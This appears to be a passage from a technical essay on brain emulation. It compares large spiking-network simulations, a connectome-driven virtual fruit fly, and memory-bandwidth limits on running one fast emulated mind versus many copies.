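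The accuracy test is also lenient. Even a small rounding difference eventually changes which neurons fire, so groups can't compare their simulations spike by spike. Instead, they compare how often neurons fire, how irregular the intervals between spikes are, and how strongly neurons' activity is correlated. In 15 minutes of model time, neuroAIx produced 0.46% more spikes than NEST. This is a good match, because two random versions of the network can differ by more than 1% on the same machine.

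But much simpler models can do well on such measures. According to Senk and colleagues, replacing every synaptic weight with its group's average does not change the correlations. A mathematical theory of the groups' average activity, which includes no individual neurons, also predicts some of the network's main statistics. So far, only direct simulation has reproduced the full distributions. This test can hardly detect differences between individual synapses, so an emulation of a particular person would have to meet a much stricter standard.

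## Testing the size estimate on whole brains

The square-millimetre network is too small to test the inventory's memory estimate or to show how a very large machine behaves. In 2013 a Japanese and German team filled the K computer with the largest network it could hold. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports that the team used NEST to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, and that one second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate. The team wired the neurons at random and did not expect to learn anything about the brain, because the run was a test of the software and the machine.

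Markus Diesmann, who led the team, predicted that exascale computers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, could simulate every neuron and synapse of a human brain. He hoped to have such a computer within a decade. CerebroSim reached the size of a human brain 13 years later on LineShine, which scored 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The table lists the main runs and one projected run.

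| Year | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Random network, K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,400 | Memory reserved for it |
| 2022 | Cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, Fugaku | 45 billion | 35 trillion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | Human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 3,503 nodes with 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 | None |
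| 2025 | Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 | None |
| 2025 | Cortex-sized network for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Projection | – | – |
| 2026 | Human brain, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not stated | None |

### The runs before CerebroSim

RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) calls the 2022 run the first human-scale simulation, although it had only about half of the brain's neurons. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated all 86 billion. They scanned the brain of their co-author Jianfeng Feng and divided it into 23,863 voxels, cubes 3 millimetres wide. They gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a second type of scan, which traces nerve fibres, to set how likely the neurons in one voxel were to connect to those in another.

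The 47.8 trillion synapses seem to be about 24 trillion connections counted twice, because the model gives each connection two types of receptor. In the model, neurons in the cortex receive an average of 1,000 connections each and those in the cerebellum 100, which comes to 23.9 trillion for the whole brain. If each connection is counted once, the average neuron has about 280, a quarter of the inventory's middle case.

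With 14,012 graphics processors, sending every spike directly would have required too many separate messages, so the program sorts the processors into groups. Processors in the same group exchange spikes directly, but a spike for another group goes first to a "bridge" processor, which passes it on. This reduces the number of messages to roughly its square root.

Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The number of spikes rose more than fourfold, but the running time less than doubled. Extrapolating from these figures suggests that the simulation would still take about 50 seconds if no neuron fired. That fits the inventory, in which updating the neurons takes more operations than handling the synapses.

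This run was also far from the limit that message latency sets on speed. The processors exchanged spikes once per millisecond of brain time, and the run was 65 times slower than real time, so there were 65 milliseconds between exchanges. With LineShine's latency, 12 rounds of messages among 3,503 nodes would take about 13 microseconds. The rest of the 65 milliseconds went on calculation, memory access, handling many messages and waiting for the slowest node.

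The mouse cortex run used Fugaku, the K computer's successor, and simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail. According to GeekWire, the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, and simulating a second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. The project page of Neulite, the program that ran the model, lists 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The run used 145,728 nodes, so each node held about 62 neurons, compared with 4.7 million in CerebroSim.

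*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* reports that 32 graphics processors ran a model of 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex about 15 times slower than real time. The model has 4 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as the mouse cortex.

The same paper contains the projection for JUPITER, Europe's exascale computer in Jülich. The team ran its simulations on up to 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, enough at the settings used for about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. For larger sizes, the team had four processes build their own shares of the network as if thousands of others existed. This shows how much memory each process needs and how long construction takes, but not how fast the network would run, because no spikes travel. Futurism mistakenly reported that the team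 had scaled a network up to the size of the human cortex and run it on JUPITER.

### How CerebroSim bundles its messages

The CerebroSim run used 294,912 processes, 16 on each node. An average process sends spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages averaging 357 bytes. A network link approaches full bandwidth only with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that if an efficient packet is 8 kilobytes, a 357-byte message uses about 4.4% of the link's capacity.

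CerebroSim therefore sends most messages through other processes. It arranges the processes in a virtual grid, which worked best in the tests with three dimensions. A process communicates directly only with those that differ from it in one coordinate. If the sides of the grid are about equal, each process has roughly 200 direct partners instead of 19,000. A message to any other process takes two or three hops. At each hop, the program packs together all messages with the same next stop. The receiving process unpacks them, keeps the ones for its own neurons and repacks the rest.

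The extra hops take time, but with an average delay of 75.7 steps, most spikes aren't urgent. The program keeps a queue for each coming step. It first sends everything that must leave in the current step, then uses the remaining capacity to send spikes that are due later. If too many early packets are in transit, it holds back more of them so that they don't obstruct urgent ones. A spike that arrives early has no effect until its proper step, so the simulation's result stays the same.

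The method hides most of the traffic but does not change the top speed, because the shortest delay is still a single step.

Feng and colleagues compared this method with the standard routines for exchanging data among all processes. Those routines send every spike to every process, which must then discard the irrelevant ones. CerebroSim's method improved the performance of the whole application by 59% to 262%, partly because processes had fewer irrelevant spikes to discard.

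### Avoiding write conflicts

Each process runs on 38 cores, which share the delivery of spikes, so two cores may change the same neuron at once. Suppose a neuron's total input is 5, and two spikes should add 2 and 3 to make 10. If both cores read the 5 before either has written its result, one writes 7 and the other writes 8. The later write replaces the earlier one, and one of the spikes is lost.

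Many programs prevent this with locks, which make one core wait until the other has finished. CerebroSim instead divides the receiving neurons among the cores before the run starts, and only a neuron's assigned core can change it. Every core reads the whole list of incoming spikes but processes only the synapses onto its own neurons. This duplicates some reading, but no core has to wait before writing. In tests on 144 to 576 nodes, this method shortened the total running time at every size.

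The speed of spike delivery still depends mostly on memory. LineShine's nodes have 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. When the program stores synapses, it runs faster if they and their index are in the fast memory. Fetching the next synapse while the core processes the current one also sped it up, but fetching further ahead slowed it down, because so few synapses are active in any step that much of the fetched data wasn't needed.

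### Regenerating synapses

CerebroSim can also run without storing synapses. A computer's random number generator is a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim derives a seed from that neuron's number and other identifying data, and the generator produces the targets, weights and delays of the neuron's synapses. The program discards these after using them and generates the same ones again the next time the neuron fires.

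Izhikevich's brain-sized network and IBM's INC-3000 also regenerated their wiring. CerebroSim's generator uses LineShine's circuits for multiplying matrices and, according to Feng and colleagues, adds almost nothing to the running time. In their test on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions, leaving out index entries for neurons with no targets on a given process reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 21.8%.

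### Why half a brain scaled worse than a whole one

In the weak-scaling test, calculation time stayed at about 2,900 seconds as the number of nodes rose from 144 to 18,432, and efficiency at the largest size was 91%. Most of the loss came from communication that the program could no longer overlap with calculation.

To test strong scaling, Feng and colleagues ran a quarter, half and all of the brain on increasing numbers of nodes. Efficiency here is the speedup divided by the factor by which the number of nodes increased.

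| Network | Nodes | Neurons per node at the largest size | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter brain | 576 to 9,216 | 2.3 million | 90% |
| Half brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 4.7 million | 93% |
| Half brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 2.3 million | 71% |
| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 4.7 million | 94% |

Simulating half a brain on 18,432 nodes gives each node half as much to calculate as simulating a whole brain. The nodes finish their calculations sooner, but the messages between them do not speed up as much, so the nodes have to wait. The last doubling of the hardware made the half-brain simulation only about 1.5 times faster.

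Too little work per node can't be the whole explanation, because the quarter brain had just as few neurons per node on 9,216 nodes and still reached 90%. The number of nodes presumably matters too, since a network spread over more processes sends more and smaller messages.

The 94% for the whole brain is therefore a poor guide to how a larger machine would perform. On about 37,000 nodes, the whole brain would have only 2.3 million neurons per node, as the half brain did, and would probably lose at least as much efficiency. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, so nobody can test this yet.

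We don't know how fast CerebroSim runs compared with a living brain, because Feng and colleagues don't report how much model time the 2,900-second run covered or how long each step was. The real-time factor would be about 3,000 if the run covered one second of brain activity, or about 30 if it covered a hundred seconds.

Counting operations doesn't settle the matter either. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would run the inventory's middle case 4.6 times faster than real time. That figure doesn't measure CerebroSim's own speed, because CerebroSim also gives every neuron random background input, which the inventory leaves out, and may perform many more operations per update.

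### Checking the inventory against the machines

The inventory's middle case allowed eight bytes per synapse, or 800 terabytes for the whole brain. Dividing each machine's memory by the number of synapses it held gives a rough check on that estimate. The K computer's figure is based on the memory the program used. The other figures are upper limits, because those programs may have left some memory free.

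| Run | Memory (terabytes) | Synapses | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | About 1,000 | 10.4 trillion | 96 |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 224 | 23.9 trillion connections | 9 |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 66 | 2.6 trillion | 25 |
| CerebroSim on 4,608 nodes | 2,654 | 100 trillion | 27 |

Only the Fudan run came close to eight bytes per synapse, and it saved memory by leaving out transmission delays and learning. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* describes the Fudan program as not storing individual synapses, although Lu and colleagues mention tables that list each neuron's connections. For a program with more features, 25 bytes per synapse is a safer assumption, so a whole brain would need 2,500 terabytes.

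Synapses that can change need more memory. The K computer run used 96 bytes per synapse, including 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons so that it could change. At that rate, a network with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 9,600 terabytes, and LineShine has about 13,000. Memory therefore no longer rules out a brain-sized network that learns, at least if the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses. If it has 10¹⁵, LineShine would have only about 13 bytes for each, far fewer than 96.

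The runs also support the inventory's conclusion that arithmetic is not the scarce resource for point neurons. CerebroSim used four-fifths of LineShine's nodes but performed 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1% of the machine's benchmark score.

For detailed neurons, Feng and colleagues cite an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the mouse cortex run. At 32 seconds of computing per second of brain time, that comes to about 26 billion operations per neuron for each second of brain time. For 86 billion such neurons, the total would be 2.2 × 10²¹, about a fifth of the figure that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives for branching neurons. At CerebroSim's sustained rate, simulating one second of brain time would take about 25 hours. The true figure might be lower, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that probably need fewer compartments.

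In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Fudan run, Wang and Aimone (2024) ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will now be the bigger challenge. They think today's largest computers are roughly powerful enough to model every synapse, but that adding learning and dendrites may eventually make neurons require more computing resources than synapses.

### Wiring that belongs to nobody

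A large simulation can have the right number of neurons without reproducing any particular person's brain. In the Fudan model, an average voxel of cortex contains about 830,000 neurons. The scans show roughly how strongly two voxels are connected, but not which neurons the fibres join or in which direction they carry signals. The program assigns these details at random, with separate probabilities for each layer and type of neuron. CerebroSim builds its network in much the same way.

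The amount of data CerebroSim uses gives an idea of how much detail about a real person's brain it leaves out. Its brain has 19,968 voxels, so a table of the connection strength between every pair has about 400 million entries and takes up 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. That table, some general rules and a seed are enough to generate all 100 trillion synapses. Storing an actual person's synapses at eight bytes each would take 500,000 times as much space as the table.

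This is also why regeneration would not work for an emulation. If learning changed a synapse's weight, the generator would still produce the old weight at the next spike. The program could keep a list of exceptions, but each entry would have to identify a synapse and give its new weight. Once most synapses had changed, the list would be as large as the data that regeneration was meant to avoid storing. A person's brain would have this problem from the start, because experience has already shaped its synapses. The emulation would have to store all their weights, and so would each copy that went on learning separately.

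Fitting a model to an individual is difficult even at the resolution of brain scans. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, describes large spiking models as poorly suited to it, because fitting requires many runs and each run takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues instead fitted a smaller network, of 200 million neurons, to Feng's scans and then gave the large network parameters drawn from the same distributions.

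The simulated scan signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones at rest, but the fitting procedure kept adjusting the model to follow the recorded signal. A network 430 times smaller than the brain also matched the scans, so the match is no evidence that the 86 billion simulated neurons work as they do in Feng's head.

### The missing behaviour

Lu and colleagues did test their simulated brain on a task. One of them lay in a scanner and rated how pleasant each of 30 pictures was. The researchers worked out which input would make the simulated brain's primary visual area match the scan, injected that input instead of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The correlation between simulated and real activity was 0.98 in the visual area, where they had fitted it, but averaged only about 0.5 across the brain. They then used a formula trained on the real brain's activity to predict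 the ratings from the simulated activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the actual ratings.

The simulated activity therefore contained some information about the person's opinions. But its input came from a scan of the same person looking at the same pictures, so some of that information may already have been in the scan. The model also could not produce a rating itself.

CerebroSim's published output consists of spike plots for 5,638 neurons, in a normal and an epileptic version of the model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans. They hope better models of blood flow will reduce it.

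The University of Electro-Communications (2025), which helped to build the mouse model, calls it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". But Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, cautioned in comments to GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate. Besides plasticity, the model lacks neuromodulators, the diffuse chemical signals that alter how neurons respond, and it represents the senses only crudely.

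RIKEN's showcase cites a prediction that whole-brain simulation will become feasible for a mouse by 2030 and for a non-human primate by 2040, with a human brain to follow after roughly another tenfold increase in computing power. By number of neurons alone, all three were feasible before 2026, but the prediction concerns simulations good enough to test whether they reproduce a brain, which also depends on measurements of real brains. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, expects that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years.

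### A fly wired from a real fly

The best attempt so far to get behaviour from an animal's own wiring used a brain simulation with less than a millionth as many synapses as CerebroSim. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly's Brain* reports that researchers mapped the wiring by hardening the brain of one adult female, cutting it into 7,050 slices and taking 21 million pictures. The map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

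The fly's 50 million synapses take up 400 megabytes at eight bytes each, so its brain fits on a laptop and doesn't test parallel hardware. The program uses the same simple kind of neuron as CerebroSim, but it has to store this particular fly's connections and can't generate them from a seed.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the brain and the body work together:

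1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The program calculates how activity spreads through the brain.
3. A few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain set the body's speed and direction or start grooming and feeding.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, which changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

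The simulated fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean itself when dusty, and eats. This is more behaviour than any of the brain-sized simulations has produced, but not all of it comes from the wiring. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the model uses only a handful of them. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each of these affects the movements. The leg movements come from separate controllers that earlier researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. The simulated eyes feed into the brain but have little influence on what the fly does.

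The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team responded by building what they called a "digital sphinx". They connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination until the worm's network could control the body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. The network learned to do this even though a worm's brain did not evolve to move six legs, so lifelike walking is weak evidence that a model's wiring is right.

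The objection is strongest for walking, which Eon's controllers had also learned by training. The choice of when to groom or feed is better evidence, because an earlier, bodiless version of the brain model had already activated the right neurons in response to sugar or a touch on the antennae. Eon warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can recover an animal's full behaviour.

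The simulated fly also lacks most of what would change its behaviour over time. Eon lists internal state, plasticity, learning and hormones as largely missing, so the fly reacts to sugar the same way whether it is hungry or full, and it doesn't remember where it found the sugar. In September 2026 researchers released a map of a male fly's central nervous system with 166,700 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Adding the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, could replace some of the hand-built link between brain and body. The rules for how synapses change would have to come from experiments on living flies.

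## Choosing hardware: one fast mind or many at ordinary speed

A fly's synapses fit in a laptop's memory, but a person's would fill the memory of thousands of chips. Operators would have to choose between buying chips that are good at running hundreds of copies of a mind at ordinary speed and chips that are good at running one mind fast. The two kinds differ mainly in how far the synaptic weights are from the circuits that use them.

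### One fetch for one use

Most processors keep their memory separate from their arithmetic circuits. Take a network of 1,000 neurons in which every neuron receives signals from all 1,000. Its million weights form a table, or matrix, with one row for each receiving neuron. To calculate a step, the processor multiplies this matrix by a vector listing the neurons' current activity. The processor uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, then not again until the next step. If the weights don't fit in the cache, the processor has to fetch all million of them for every step.

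Now suppose 100 copies of the network run together with the same weights. The processor can use each weight for all 100 vectors before it fetches the next one, so it does 100 times as much arithmetic without fetching any more weights. Engineers call such a group a batch.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches. At one byte per weight, it is 2 for a single copy and 200 for a batch of 100, leaving aside the small amount of data for the neurons' activity. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the resulting speed limit as

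operations per second = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The two limits are equal when the intensity matches the chip's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models a chip based on Nvidia's Blackwell generation that performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads 4 terabytes per second. The chip can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Running a single mind takes two operations per byte, so some of the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle until the batch reaches about 280 copies.

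*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* works through an example with 20 of Nvidia's older H100 chips and a network of 1.6 trillion weights. The arithmetic for one step takes 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. A batch of 100 raises this to about 20%.

From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Fetching data also takes far more energy than calculating, so batching saves electricity as well as time. Patel and Singh put a 64-bit read from external memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

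### Byrnes and Cannell on 300 clones

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 brain-like agents in real time or faster, provided the agents shared most of their memory. Cannell thought it less likely that such a cluster could run one agent much faster.

Byrnes asked Cannell why in an online exchange. Suppose a graphics processor can do as many operations per second as a brain but has only a 300th of the memory. Then 300 of them have enough memory for one mind and enough computing power for 300 minds. As Byrnes understood the plan, Cannell would run 300 clones at human speed and repeatedly merge their thoughts into one working memory. Byrnes doubted that this would achieve much more than one thought at a time. He thought it seemed better to run a single mind 300 times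 faster, with each chip simulating a contiguous piece of the brain so that most connections stayed within a chip.

Cannell replied that the main problem was too little reuse of weights, rather than the connections between chips. The chips reach full speed only if they use each weight about 1,000 times per fetch, and a single mind uses each weight once. A single mind would run in real time at best, so nearly all of the arithmetic capacity would go unused. Designers have to share the weights to use that capacity, and Cannell listed three ways to do it.

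Convolutional networks reuse weights across space by applying the same small set to every patch of an image, which works well for the early stages of vision. But Cannell estimates that roughly half of the brain handles higher-level functions such as planning and language, where neighbouring regions don't repeat the same calculation.

Designers can also share one set of weights across agents, which is called batching. This works for any network, but each agent needs space for its own inputs, activity, and short- and medium-term memory.

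Transformers, the networks behind large language models, share weights across time by processing perhaps 1,000 positions in a text at once. This rules out recurrence, in which a network's results feed back into its next step, because steps that run at the same time can't use each other's results.

Sharing across time works only when the whole sequence already exists, as when a language model reads a question. When the model writes an answer, each word depends on the words before it, so the processor uses each weight only once per fetch. A mind's next thought likewise depends on its last one. Batching is therefore the only one of Cannell's three options that uses the idle arithmetic capacity while a whole mind is thinking, and it does so by running more minds.

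### What extra speed costs

Arithmetic supports part of Cannell's reply. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, or 42 times per second. If one mind fills 300 of these chips, they all read at the same time, so the mind can take 42 steps per second. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* assumed that a brain-like network needs 100 steps for each second of its own time. On that assumption, the mind would run at 0.42 times the speed of a brain.

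But Cannell also claimed that going from a thousand processors to a million would allow more instances but would not speed up a single mind. That doesn't follow from the memory bottleneck. With ten times as many chips, each holds a tenth of the mind and reads it in 2.4 milliseconds, so the mind can take 420 steps per second. The table extends this calculation, assuming that the chips exchange data in rounds after each step, with LineShine's latency of 1.07 microseconds per round.

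| Chips | Data on each | Reading time (ms) | Message time (ms) | Steps per second | Speed relative to a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 GB | 24 | 0.01 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 3,000 | 8 GB | 2.4 | 0.01 | 420 | 4.2 |
| 30,000 | 800 MB | 0.24 | 0.02 | 3,900 | 39 |
| 300,000 | 80 MB | 0.024 | 0.02 | 23,000 | 230 |

Speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips up to 30,000. At 300,000 chips, sending messages takes nearly as long as reading, and doubling the number of chips would raise the speed only to about 300 times that of a brain. Byrnes had that speedup in mind, but reaching it takes 2,000 times as many chips as Byrnes proposed. Real message exchanges would take longer than this estimate assumes.

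Davies and colleagues find the same pattern when they simulate a language model with 405 billion weights. Using 16 times as many chips, 128 instead of 8, makes it only 9 times as fast for a single user, raising the speed from 86 to 776 tokens (word fragments) per second. If the time spent reading from memory falls 16-fold, synchronisation must take up more than 40% of each step on the larger system. They conclude that the extra memory bandwidth helps little unless each synchronisation takes about a microsecond.

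Ten times the speed for ten times the chips may not sound like a bad deal, since each step costs the same as before. But the larger machine could do far more thinking in total. Davies and colleagues calculate the reading time for a batch in a way that amounts to

time per step = (shared weights + copies × private state) ÷ total bandwidth

If each copy's private state, the data it must keep for itself, is 1% of the size of the weights, a single copy on the 3,000 chips would run about 4 times as fast as a brain. Running a hundred copies would double the amount of data to read, so each would run about twice as fast as a brain. Together they would do about 50 times as much thinking as the single copy.

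An operator can gain both speed and copies by spreading the weights over more chips, which speeds up the whole batch and frees memory for more copies. Running only one mind gives up a lot of total thinking for a modest gain in speed. As an operator speeds up a mind, the memory bottleneck makes it expensive to run long before it reaches the speed limit set by latency.

### When few neurons fire

These figures assume that every weight takes part in every step. In the inventory's middle case, a neuron fires once per second, so only about 1% of the synapses carry a spike in any 10-millisecond step. Hardware made for full matrices would process the other 99% too. The commenter who assumed 100 steps per second estimated that using such hardware would increase the arithmetic from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Silent neurons account for a factor of 100, and unconnected pairs of neurons, which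 still take up places in the matrix, account for at least another factor of 10.

Byrnes told another commenter that a programmer could replace each set of active neurons with a serial number, but an emulation has to reproduce the spikes.

An emulation would therefore fetch only the synapses of neurons that have just fired, as assumed in the inventory. Doing this in real time means reading 800 terabytes per second. Storing the 800 terabytes of synapses takes 10,000 H100s, which together can read 33,500 terabytes per second. By this measure, they could run the mind 42 times faster than real time, so Cannell's limit would not apply.

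The program also needs 14 bytes per neuron at every 0.1-millisecond step. If this data does not fit in the cache, reading it takes another 12,000 terabytes per second, which lowers the limit to 2.6 times real time. If the shortest transmission delay is 1 millisecond, the program can load each neuron's data once and advance the neuron by ten steps, which raises the limit to about 17 times real time.

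Scattered reads slow the program further. According to Ma and Patterson, the latest high-bandwidth memory delivers at least 32 bytes per read, so fetching a single 8-byte synapse wastes three-quarters of the transfer. Mishra (2026) estimates in *The Dimensionality Gap* that graphics processors achieve only 1 to 10% of their peak bandwidth when they access scattered locations. At those rates, reading the synapses alone would limit the mind to 0.4 to 4 times real time. Keeping strongly connected neurons on the same chip would reduce this loss by making the lists of synapses longer.

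Mishra argues that bandwidth is a fundamental barrier to emulating brains on chips like the H100. If each neuron has 7,000 synapses and fires once per second, the emulation needs 4,800 terabytes per second, about 1,400 times what one H100 provides. Even at a tenth of that firing rate, Mishra expects the gap to take 20 to 30 years to close. But a brain would have to run on many chips anyway, because storing its synapses at eight bytes each would take about 60,000 H100s. That is over 40 times as many as the bandwidth requires at one spike per second. Mishra concedes that a large enough cluster could emulate a brain but considers it impractical because of its size and power consumption.

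Sparse activity also removes most of the benefit of batching. Suppose 1,000 copies of an emulation run together, each neuron fires about once per second of brain time, and the program delivers spikes every millisecond of brain time. Each neuron then fires in an average of one copy per millisecond. If the copies' activity is unrelated, about 1.6 copies on average use each list of synapses fetched from memory, compared with 1,000 in a network that uses every weight at every step. Sharing weights that don't change would still save space, but little reading time. Cannell's case for running many copies is therefore much weaker for spiking emulations than for artificial networks that work with full matrices.

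### Keeping the weights next to the arithmetic

Chip designers can shorten the time it takes to fetch data by moving memory closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The table lists five designs that Davies and colleagues modelled. The last three columns are calculated from their figures and the middle case's 800 terabytes. SRAM is the fast on-chip memory that processors use for their caches.

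| Design | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read it all | Operations per byte | Chips for one brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent high-bandwidth memory | 96 | 4 | 24 ms | 560 | 8,300 |
| Next generation of the same | 192 | 18 | 11 ms | 125 | 4,200 |
| Memory stacked in 3D | 36 | 30 | 1.2 ms | 75 | 22,000 |
| SRAM only | 0.5 | 117 | 0.004 ms | 10 | 1.6 million |
| SRAM on a whole wafer | 11 | 2,250 | 0.005 ms | 12 | 73,000 |

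The chip with only SRAM reads its entire memory more than 5,000 times faster than the chip in the first row, but one brain would need 1.6 million of these chips. Each chip can do only about 10 operations per byte it reads, so a batch of five copies is enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and every additional copy slows down the others. Someone who owned such chips would therefore have good reason to run a few minds very fast rather than hundreds of copies together. Communication between chips would then limit the speed.

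Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied entirely on SRAM. Language models soon outgrew these chips, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies had to add external memory. Davies and colleagues find that designs with external memory still produce more total output per dollar and per watt, while SRAM designs generate each user's output faster.

Engineers can also add small processors to the memory chips. This approach, called processing in memory, gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, according to Ma and Patterson. However, each processor works on a bank of only 32 to 64 megabytes, and the manufacturing process for memory produces slow, power-hungry logic. The middle-case brain would need 12.5 million banks of 64 megabytes, each holding about 6,900 neurons from a cube of tissue less than half a millimetre wide. Many connections would cross between banks.

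For language models in data centres, Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processors on separate chips very close to the memory. The gain in bandwidth per watt is smaller, at two to five times, but each piece of memory can be 16 to 32 gigabytes. A 32-gigabyte piece would hold about 3.4 million neurons, which would keep far more of a brain's connections inside it. Stacked chips are harder to cool. Running the arithmetic more slowly can help, and it reduces overall speed only a little when the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

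High-bandwidth flash, which Ma and Patterson also recommend, is better for capacity than for speed. One proposed stack holds 512 gigabytes, so fewer than 1,600 stacks would hold the brain, but reading a whole stack takes about 0.3 seconds. Each read takes microseconds to start and delivers 4,096 bytes, most of which are wasted if the program needs only one synapse. Flash also wears out when a program writes to it often, so it suits minds whose weights seldom change.

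Commenters on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* discussed building the weights permanently into a chip's circuits. One estimated that a custom design costs about a million dollars, and another expected it to cost more. A mind on such a chip could not learn by changing its weights, and each new version would need a new chip.

### Neuromorphic and analogue chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout with many small cores, each storing its own neurons' synapses near the circuits that update them. They do much of their work only when spikes arrive. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* puts their ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth close to 1, compared with around 1,000 for graphics processors. Such a chip can run a single mind without leaving most of its arithmetic capacity idle, so Cannell expects this kind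 of hardware to run brain-sized minds at high speed.

Today's neuromorphic chips have far fewer neurons than a brain. Mishra lists Intel's Loihi 2 as having about a million neurons and using about 1 watt. Matching the human brain's neuron count would take about 86,000 of these chips and 86 kilowatts, not counting the network between them. Mishra proposes stacking at least ten layers of neuromorphic circuits and connecting them with light. The first device would have a billion neurons, about 1% of a brain, but Mishra calls the design speculative. A commenter on the memory bandwidth post, who had been excited about neuromorphic computing around 2010, thought it still seemed about a decade away.

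In BrainScaleS-2, the analogue system that runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, every synapse is a separate circuit that stores its own weight, so the system does not fetch weights while it simulates. Each chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses would take roughly 760 million chips. Each weight has only 64 possible values. The system can learn because small processors on the chip can change the weights during a run.

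Analogue hardware cannot trade its speed for more copies, because each circuit simulates one neuron continuously, at a speed that depends on its electrical components. A second copy of the mind therefore needs a second set of circuits. No two analogue circuits behave exactly alike, so operators have to calibrate each chip, and a mind copied to another set of chips might behave slightly differently.

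## Counting the copies a machine can hold

Digital copies of a mind, unlike analogue ones, can share a machine, and how many it can run depends on three quotients:

- copies by arithmetic = operations per second the machine performs ÷ operations per second each copy needs
- copies by memory = (total memory − shared memory) ÷ private memory of each copy
- copies by bandwidth = (total bandwidth − traffic for shared data) ÷ traffic for each copy's own data

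The number of copies the machine can run is the smallest of the three numbers, rounded down. Shared memory holds what no copy has changed since copying, mostly synaptic weights. Private memory holds a copy's current activity, its recent memories and anything it has learned since copying.

The operator has to choose a speed before counting the copies. A copy that runs at half speed needs half the arithmetic per second and half the bandwidth, but the same amount of memory.

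### Four copies or one faster mind

The simplest arrangement gives each copy its own nodes, with nothing shared between copies. CerebroSim's whole brain needs at least 4,608 nodes. Its largest run used 18,432, which could hold four copies instead of running one brain 3.8 times as fast. Feng and colleagues never ran several brains at once, but separate copies don't wait for one another, so each of the four should run about as well as one alone.

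The table compares the options. Speeds are relative to the smallest run of the same network, and total thinking is the number of copies times their speed.

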